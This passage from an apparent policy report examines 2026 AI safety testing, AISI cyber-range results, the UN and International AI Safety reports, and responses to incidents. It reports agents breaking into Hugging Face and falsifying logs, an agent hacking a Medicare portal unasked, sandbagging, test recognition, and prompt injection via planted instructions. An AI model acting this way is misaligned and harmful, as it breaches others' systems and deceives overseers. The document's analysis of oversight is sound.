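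Staff have to run each task several times because a model's output is partly random, so it may fail at a task it completed the day before. AISI usually makes five or ten attempts. It also limits the number of tokens, or short pieces of words, that the model may process on each attempt. A low limit makes old and new models easier to compare, but it understates the abilities of the newest models, which gain most from extra tokens.

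Deciding what to publish is harder in this field than in most, because a full description of a dangerous test may help an attacker, and a developer could train its next model on the answers. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute advises being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details. AISI publishes summaries of its results. It also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns findings like these into advice for businesses.

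### What the joint tests found

Network members have carried out three joint tests. The first, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 at the network's launch in November 2024, showed that small differences in method could change the results. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* dates the second to 11 February 2025. It examined whether safeguards held up in conversation in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine of these languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

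The third test, on agents, is the most informative. The network published it in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Every member except the United States took part, although the participants used an American version of one set of tasks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of testing. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked the AI agent for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. The remaining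 requests were innocent but easy to mishandle. For example, a user might ask the agent to write to a contact when two people in the address book had the same name, and a careful agent would ask which one.

The email accounts and banks were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. The testers gave the tasks to two unnamed models, a large proprietary one and a smaller one that anyone can download. People marked each attempt pass or fail. Averaged across the languages, the large model passed about 46% of the time and the small one about 23%. The best results in the earlier conversation test had been around 99%.

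Those figures make the agents look somewhat more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless job or, on the easily mishandled jobs, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks properly. Better agents will make fewer such mistakes, but they will also be better at completing a fraud. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the test couldn't show how safely these agents would behave once they were more competent.

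English scored slightly higher overall than the other languages, at about 40%, but it led only for the large model. The testers ran each model once in each language, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

Institutes would like to use AI models as judges because people mark slowly, so the testers tried two. Depending on the language, one model's marks differed from the human markers' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. They treated one request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, for example. Their marks differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so AI marking works worst in the languages of countries that have few testers.

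Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. The testers counted at least seven cases in English. In one, an agent invented a false identity as asked, then warned against doing so in real life. If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

Britain led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and the Australian team used the same two sets of hacking exercises and the same two models. They began with identical settings to check that their equipment matched, then each varied different ones. Seah and colleagues analysed all the teams' results together, so their main figures show how much the settings mattered, not how much results differed between the British and Australian laboratories.

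Most settings had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and making the output more random lowered the performance of only one of the two models. The choice of exercises had by far the largest effect.

Luck also affected the results. The easier set had 79 tasks, and across ten attempts one model solved 45 of them on some attempts but not on others, while the other model did so on 39. Two laboratories that each made a single attempt could therefore easily have reported opposite results on about half the tasks, even with the same model and equipment. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

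The human markers in the fraud strand disagreed about how to grade cases, and more attempts would not fix this. Some marked every case as a pass or a fail, while others more readily recorded that neither applied. They also had to decide whether an agent does anything wrong when it sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Two countries with different privacy laws might never agree on that, even with good testers.

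Members have therefore mostly learned how to test models, as they set out to do. This is useful because a small institute can't rely on a larger one's results unless it knows how the larger one got them.

### What the British institute found in 2026

AISI's 2026 cyber tests show what permanent staff can find out between summits. All the results in this table appeared after the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and well before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

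| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
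| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16.

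Three successes in ten attempts is an imprecise measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For a company with a badly protected network, it may matter more that the rate was no longer zero, because an attacker can try again. But the simulated company had no security team, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A real attacker who set off alarms while failing might not get a second attempt, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

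In May AISI reported on a newer version of the same model, which had six successes, up from three. That rise could easily be luck. The newer version also had three successes on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a government that tests a model only once may soon be relying on an outdated result.

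AISI also had to keep revising its estimate of how quickly the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling. The estimate was every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. AISI acknowledges weaknesses in these estimates. Only six of its short exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two new models solved nearly all of those, so the exercises had become too easy to measure them properly.

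Test methods became outdated just as quickly. In the 2025 joint test, agents gained almost nothing from budgets beyond a million tokens, so larger budgets could have seemed a waste of money. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a route through it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported that two OpenAI models had solved it on every completed attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

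Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a mistake in the test's set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended, though no passwords. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside, and is weaker evidence that they could break in from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The simulation was still not trivially easy, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

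AISI's staff study these models all year, and they still misjudged how long their own test would last. This is a reason to have such staff, since someone who looked at the subject once a year would have been further behind, but also a reason not to treat their forecasts as settled.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, officials showed the results to the British prime minister before he said on 30 November that the time had come to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. He may have been planning to say so anyway, but few other cases show so directly that a leader had seen a specific technical finding before speaking about AI.

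### What the institutes cannot do

AISI can't require a company to hand over a model, so access is voluntary and its extent varies. Access has improved since the slow start after Bletchley Park, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied unreleased versions. The first results from Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI says it expects to test other companies' models.

AISI can't stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its findings, with stricter safeguards than the tested version had. If AISI had thought those safeguards too weak, it could have told the company and ministers, but ministers would have had to find some other power to act. A veto might not help, because companies that now share unreleased models voluntarily would have a reason to share less.

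Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took action against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its work around the end of September. The pause meant that one of the world's best-equipped government testers could not run its most important cyber tests for several weeks.

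Each institute also answers to its own government. NIST (2026) stated in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Most governments would also promote their own interests, but less openly. This becomes a problem when a test shows that one country's leading company has built something dangerous to all the others, because no member of the network works on behalf of all the countries at risk.

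The members also have very different resources. Britain's taskforce began with £100 million, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute's first year. In the joint cyber test, the British, European and Australian teams ran the models, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. This division of work was sensible, but it left the latter three teams without practice in running the exercises. In written guidance, the French institute advises evaluators who are short of time, staff and computing power to start with light tests, and only on questions where the result would change somebody's decision.

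Kenya is the only African member, and its team wrote ten of the fraud tasks. There are no members from Latin America or South Asia, including India, which hosted the largest AI summit so far. Members have, however, tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

China is also absent from the network, which grew out of a leaders' text from Seoul that China had not endorsed. The institutes can still test models from several leading Chinese developers, which publish them for anyone to download. AISI has tested two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, abilities that only a few companies controlled in spring 2026 will soon be available to anyone with enough computing power.

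But outsiders can test a Chinese model only after its developer publishes it, which is too late to prevent its release. If China's own testers found something alarming, they could not report it as members of the network, because China does not belong to it.

### Whether the summits deserve the credit

Velasco and colleagues count the national institutes, including the British and American ones, among the summits' early achievements. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, now runs AISI.

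The British institute's money and first staff came from a taskforce that was older than the plan for a summit, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the institute and the summit as two responses to the same worry. The summit still helped the institute considerably, because it brought the companies together and got four of them to agree to testing, which the institute can't do without their consent. The companies were slow to keep their word.

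The American case is harder to judge. The summit may well have determined when the Biden administration announced its institute. But the administration had already obtained voluntary promises from AI companies that summer, and NIST was an obvious place for work on testing.

The case for crediting the summits is much stronger for the network. No government can found a network alone, and six months before this one existed, leaders in Seoul stated in writing that they wanted it. All nine member countries had attended the Bletchley Park summit, but so had 19 countries that are not members in their own right, five of which belong to the EU. The summits seem to have helped connect governments that wanted an institute, but there is little sign that they persuaded others to start one.

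National governments have made the important decisions about the institutes since then. The Paris and New Delhi declarations gave them no new tasks. Britain kept its institute through a change of government in 2024 and then narrowed its mandate. The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its direction. Either government could close its institute without breaking a commitment it signed at a summit.

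## The two international scientific reports on AI

Two groups of experts assess published AI research for governments. A safety institute can tell a minister what one model did in one set of tests, but a minister who wants to know how AI is affecting jobs, whether chatbots give safe medical advice, or how likely people are to lose control of an AI agent has to rely on the published research.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group that writes the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

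### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The Safety Report has followed the summit calendar. An interim version came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second full edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

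Planning for that edition ran from February to July 2025. More than 30 people wrote it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN; a group of senior researchers, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu; and a mix of companies and civil society organisations.

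The writers decided which comments to accept. The governments' nominees could offer only technical feedback, so a government could object to a sentence but not remove it. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. These companies can correct mistakes that no outsider would spot, but they also have reason to ask for more favorable wording, and readers have to trust the writers to tell the two kinds of comment apart.

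The first full edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. After consulting widely, the team dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. These risks include misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy.

The team also drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe how AI might develop by 2030. Progress could slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. That range is too wide to plan around as a forecast, but ministers can use it to check whether a policy would work in all three cases.

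### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN took longer to set up its scientific panel. In October 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, created an advisory body on AI, which recommended the panel in September 2024. Governments accepted the recommendation that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The General Assembly then took 11 months to agree on the panel's rules.

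The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects when members think them necessary. Members assess existing research and do not test models themselves. They also have to leave out military AI, which includes some of the most dangerous uses governments might make of the technology.

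After an open call, Guterres recommended 40 of more than 2,600 candidates to the Assembly. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The resolution required regional and gender balance, and "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply.

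Members must disclose their conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their three-year term. The resolution requires donations to the panel to be public, but doesn't require the UN to publish what members disclose. This is a weakness because, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes, some members come from the private sector. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now runs a research laboratory. His experience is useful to a panel that writes about computing power, but readers can weigh an expert's judgement better if they know what interests he still holds.

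The resolution also required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The 40 members come from 37 countries, including Iran, Israel, Russia and Poland.

### A first report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Ressa told reporters at the launch that members had written the text in about a month and a half. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the panel on its content.

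The report represents a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree tend to move towards the centre. If she is right, governments should read its warnings as a minimum. But consensus can also favour statements too general for anyone to object to, and six weeks left little time to make them more precise.

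The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325 created both the panel and this annual meeting. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and governments, companies and members of the public sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to the United Nations (2026). Its themes were AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported that Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

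All 193 UN members can take part in the Dialogue, so no host chooses which governments to invite. It produces only a summary by its co-chairs, who don't need every government to agree to the wording. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have a harder job because they must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on what to prioritise. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its* (2026) expects the panel's first full annual report to inform that meeting.

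| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Leaders at the Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
| Appointment | Governments nominate advisers, but not the writers | The secretary-general recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Independence | The writers have full discretion over the text | Members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions from governments |
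| Scope | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Funding | The British institute and Mila supply the secretariat's staff | Existing UN resources, plus donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
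| Timetable | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026, a brief in September 2026, first full report due in 2027 |

Funding could become a problem for the UN panel. The General Assembly gave it no new budget, and the panel's secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without the four donors. Guterres opened the launch by complaining that UN members do not always pay their dues in full and on time. Fudan University's commentators pointed out that a body meant to serve developing countries relies on rich governments and a foundation. The Safety Report depends even more on one government, since nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for the British institute.

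### Where the United States and China stand

China has taken part in both reports. It is among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers. But none of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese, so its writers had less chance to hear from the engineers who know the Chinese models best.

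The United States is not on the list of nominating countries, although many of the writers work at American universities and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The list doesn't show whether the US government refused to nominate anyone or just didn't.

The US position on the UN panel is much clearer. The United States did not ask for a vote on the resolution in August 2025. According to Particle.news, it asked for one less than six months later, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also reported a strong American objection. The United Nations recorded that the Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine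 abstained, and another 72 members did not vote.

The objection was apparently to the UN's role, not to the candidates' quality. Two of the 40, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are American, the maximum for any country.

China also has two members. It did not oppose the list or abstain, and the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke for China as well as itself, welcomed the names and regretted the call for a vote. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the panel's main warnings without criticism in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and Fudan University praised the report. Neither is a statement of government policy, but both are consistent with China's support for the bloc's position.

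The panel can work despite American opposition because its members assess published research, which they can read without any government's permission. But the opposition makes it easier for American officials to ignore the panel's findings. This is a serious limitation because, according to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters.

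### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Both groups concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that more models could now tell a test from real use and that models also exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. In July, the UN panel added that a model might deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, either because someone had instructed it to or by its own choice.

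The two groups also agreed that much of AI risk management depends on the companies. Bengio and colleagues found that most of it was still voluntary. The UN panel noted that no outsider checks developers' risk thresholds against a common standard, and that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

The two reports differed more in tone than in substance. Bengio and colleagues recorded some progress. For example, companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The UN panel was blunter. It judged a company's power to prevent misuse "currently insufficient" even when the company keeps its model on its own computers, which is when that power is greatest. A company has almost no such power once it has released a model for anyone to download.

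To show how weak protections can be, the panel cited attacks on AI agents that write software. Attackers hid instructions in documents the agents would read, and the agents ran harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Safeguards built around English-speaking users might miss a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

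This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the two reports are not independent. Bengio leads both groups, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including for its claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

The UN panel cites the original experiments on models that recognise when they are being tested, so a sceptical official can check them. The safety institutes' joint tests are better confirmation, because the institutes' own staff saw that some agents noticed they were in a simulation.

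Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes faster than researchers can study it, but their accounts differ in one way that could affect a minister's decision. Bengio and colleagues explain that a government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting. A minister who read only that summary could conclude that any rule is better than none, although Ressa said at the launch that policy also fails when governments act without evidence.

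### Whether any government has acted on them

There is clearer evidence that the reports reached governments than that they changed any decision. Guterres had the UN report sent to every government on the day it came out and told them, "Do not wait", according to the UN Secretary-General's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the report an "essential tool" for policymakers but did not mention anything a government had done because of the previous edition.

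Governments made little use of the Safety Report at the New Delhi summit, although the summit was a good opportunity to do so. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the report. He highlighted tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a certain step if its model shows a certain ability. He also called the world's methods for managing AI risks immature.

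The declaration from the summit later that month did not include the thresholds or if-then commitments. Officials may have settled the wording before the Safety Report came out, but the host government's own minister had drawn attention to these ideas in print.

The most powerful governments may have little need for such reports. The American government halted two of Anthropic's models in June. A reporter from Al Jazeera said at the UN launch that it had restored access the night before, so American officials made both decisions before the panel published anything. They also had their own testers and could call the company directly.

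The reports should matter more to governments that have no AI testers of their own to consult. According to a UN count cited by the panel, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A free summary by independent experts may be the only advice on AI that a small ministry gets from anyone other than a company trying to sell it something.

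There are signs of interest from such governments. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, many of the questions were about countries' dependence on AI they do not control. These questions do not show that governments are using the reports. Better evidence would be a law, budget or procurement rule that cites one of the reports in support of a particular choice. By early December 2026 the UN report had been out for only five months, which is too short a time to pass most laws. The Safety Report has been out since January 2025, so it is fairer to expect results from it.

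### The case against having two reports

Both reports cover cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and manipulation, and both take up the time of a small pool of experts. The 2026 Safety Report is about 150 pages long, excluding references, and the UN report is fewer than 60 pages in total. A ministry with one official working on AI may not get through either.

The Safety Report's team narrowed its scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The panel covers much that would be out of place in a study of frontier risks, such as machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated a sentence about intravenous antibiotics as one about intravenous insecticides. A health minister in the region needs to know about such errors before a hospital buys translation software, and probably needs this information more than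 an estimate of when AI will automate AI research.

Having two reports also means that governments would still have one if the other ended. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, and Britain could withdraw its staff from the Safety Report at any time.

The UN panel could save effort by relying on the Safety Report for frontier risks and spending its own time on health, farming and languages. But its members would then depend on a text that British officials help to organise. The Group of 77 has consistently asked that developing countries have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and is unlikely to be satisfied with a summary of others' findings. Some duplication is reasonable to give those countries a fair part, but it does more harm when readers mistake the overlapping reports for independent ones.

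### How quickly the reports go out of date

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. In July, the UN panel reported over a billion users of conversational AI. The panel's data ran only to May, which Ressa admitted "already feels like a while ago". Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, so an official who relied on a year-old score would have badly underestimated the newest models.

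The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes briefs between its annual reports. It issued the first on 21 September, about ten weeks after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explains that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of an AI system were all present: the system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it do so.

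The panel separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the lack of a prediction as reassuring. The brief took ten weeks, which is quick for 40 scientists with other jobs. It was ready for the leaders who gathered in New York that week, but came far too late to help contain the attack.

The reports' broader findings also stay accurate for longer than their figures. For example, outsiders depended on the companies' own test results in February, July and September, even as the models changed.

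Frequent publication cannot solve every problem, because some of the research is slow. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI and employment take a year or two, so they often cover the effects of models that companies have since replaced. Both groups can update a chart of test scores every month, but they cannot tell a labour minister how this year's models have affected wages until economists have collected the data.

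### Governments' influence on the experts

Governments may appoint scientists who will protect them. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN panel because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news. The resolution encourages this to some extent by giving weight to governments' nominations. Each member has formally promised not to take instructions from any government, but might still break that promise under pressure at home.

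The report itself gives some reassurance about its independence, because it contains passages that governments with real control over the drafting would probably have removed. Members from China, Iran and Russia put their names to a text that warns of mass surveillance and "authoritarian capture". It also cites a study of 37 countries, in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. The American members put their names to the same text, which repeatedly criticises how much power American companies hold.

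The panel's report also shows traces of diplomatic caution. A passage on elections describes automated phone calls in which a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" urged people not to vote, but it does not name the person or the country. Leaving out the names does little harm here, but it would do more in an account of a government that had ignored a warning.

The panel protects itself mainly by refusing to make recommendations. Bengio argued that politics would distort the evidence if scientists told governments what to do, and he cited the wrangling over the UN climate panel's summaries as a warning. The refusal frustrated reporters at the launch. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine models before release, and both co-chairs replied that this was not their role.

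Evidence and advice are harder to separate than that answer suggests, and an official who disliked some of the panel's ideas could reasonably call them recommendations. The panel compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aviation, where outsiders assess safety, and lists national or regional safety institutes among the ways to build capacity. It also calls a permanent UN platform for talks with developers "one promising option".

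Bengio's team, which writes the Safety Report, does not answer to the UN, and governments can only advise its writers. The United States did not nominate an adviser in 2026, although Australia, Canada, Japan and most of its other close allies did. This suggests that its objections went beyond appointment by governments.

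## How governments coordinated after the AI incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. Three weeks later, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next AI summit was almost a year away, so governments had to respond through meetings already planned for other reasons or arrange new ones. Their response up to early December helps show how they coordinate on AI when no summit is near.

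### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, so no government could have got an explanation from OpenAI in the first four days after the announcement.

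The company publicly disclosed the incident before the end of July, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes. On 26 August it published a full report, alongside reports from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. These dates don't show when either company first spoke to a government.

### How Australia found out about the Medicare portal

The Australian record is much fuller. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the papers, and on 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these messages.

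Medicare is Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics website belonging to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

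| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
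| 17 September | The responsible minister's senior advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it from New York, where it is still 23 September | 97 |

Albanese dated the access to 18 June, the date in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. The email came 83 days later, although counting from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email gives 84.

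For up to 54 of those days, nobody had noticed the incident. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI. Only better monitoring, by the developer or the website's owner, could have shortened this delay. Better monitoring might also have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI would have known by late June that one of its agents had hacked a real website.

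OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. A legal deadline might have shortened this delay. The company wrote to an address that the public uses to report security flaws, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay, between the email's arrival and the news reaching the prime minister's office. Staff had to check that the flaw was real, and they rated the incident "low" in impact. That was defensible as a judgement of the damage to one statistics website, but a rating based on damage leaves out the more worrying fact that a developer's agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to.

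The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after someone in the minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute. The sender suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute had opened only that year, which may be why nobody thought to involve it sooner.

The minister's office also worried that OpenAI might disclose the incident first. On 18 September, a staff member cited news reports that the company would publish incidents within six or 12 business days, depending on whether they needed investigation. The government was therefore learning OpenAI's disclosure rules from the press during the incident. Information Age's timeline for these nine days shows no contact with another government, although health agencies elsewhere might have wanted to check their own websites.

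Albanese was in New York when he announced the breach, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He had spoken that day to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken "way too long". He also announced a taskforce to review the incident. The government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027.

### The G20 ministers and the Security Council

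A week after the detailed reports on Hugging Face, the G20's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill and endorsed the Carolina Principles, which favour light regulation. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, who had raised the attacks by rogue models, said afterwards that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries" on AI (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

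Eastland describes the US action against two Anthropic models in June as a temporary bar on foreign access, which also affected close allies in Europe. The US government could act quickly against a model it considered dangerous, but its measure preserved access only for Americans.

On 23 September, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Such briefings do not oblige the Council's members to act. In the same city that day, Albanese disclosed that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell his government about a breach. Prompt notice of such breaches would have been at least as useful to Council members as a general account of AI's risks.

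### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of a US-China emergency channel on AI to Xi Jinping's 2023 visit to Woodside, California, where the two governments held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls. That November, the two countries agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

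Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House was considering a channel by May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

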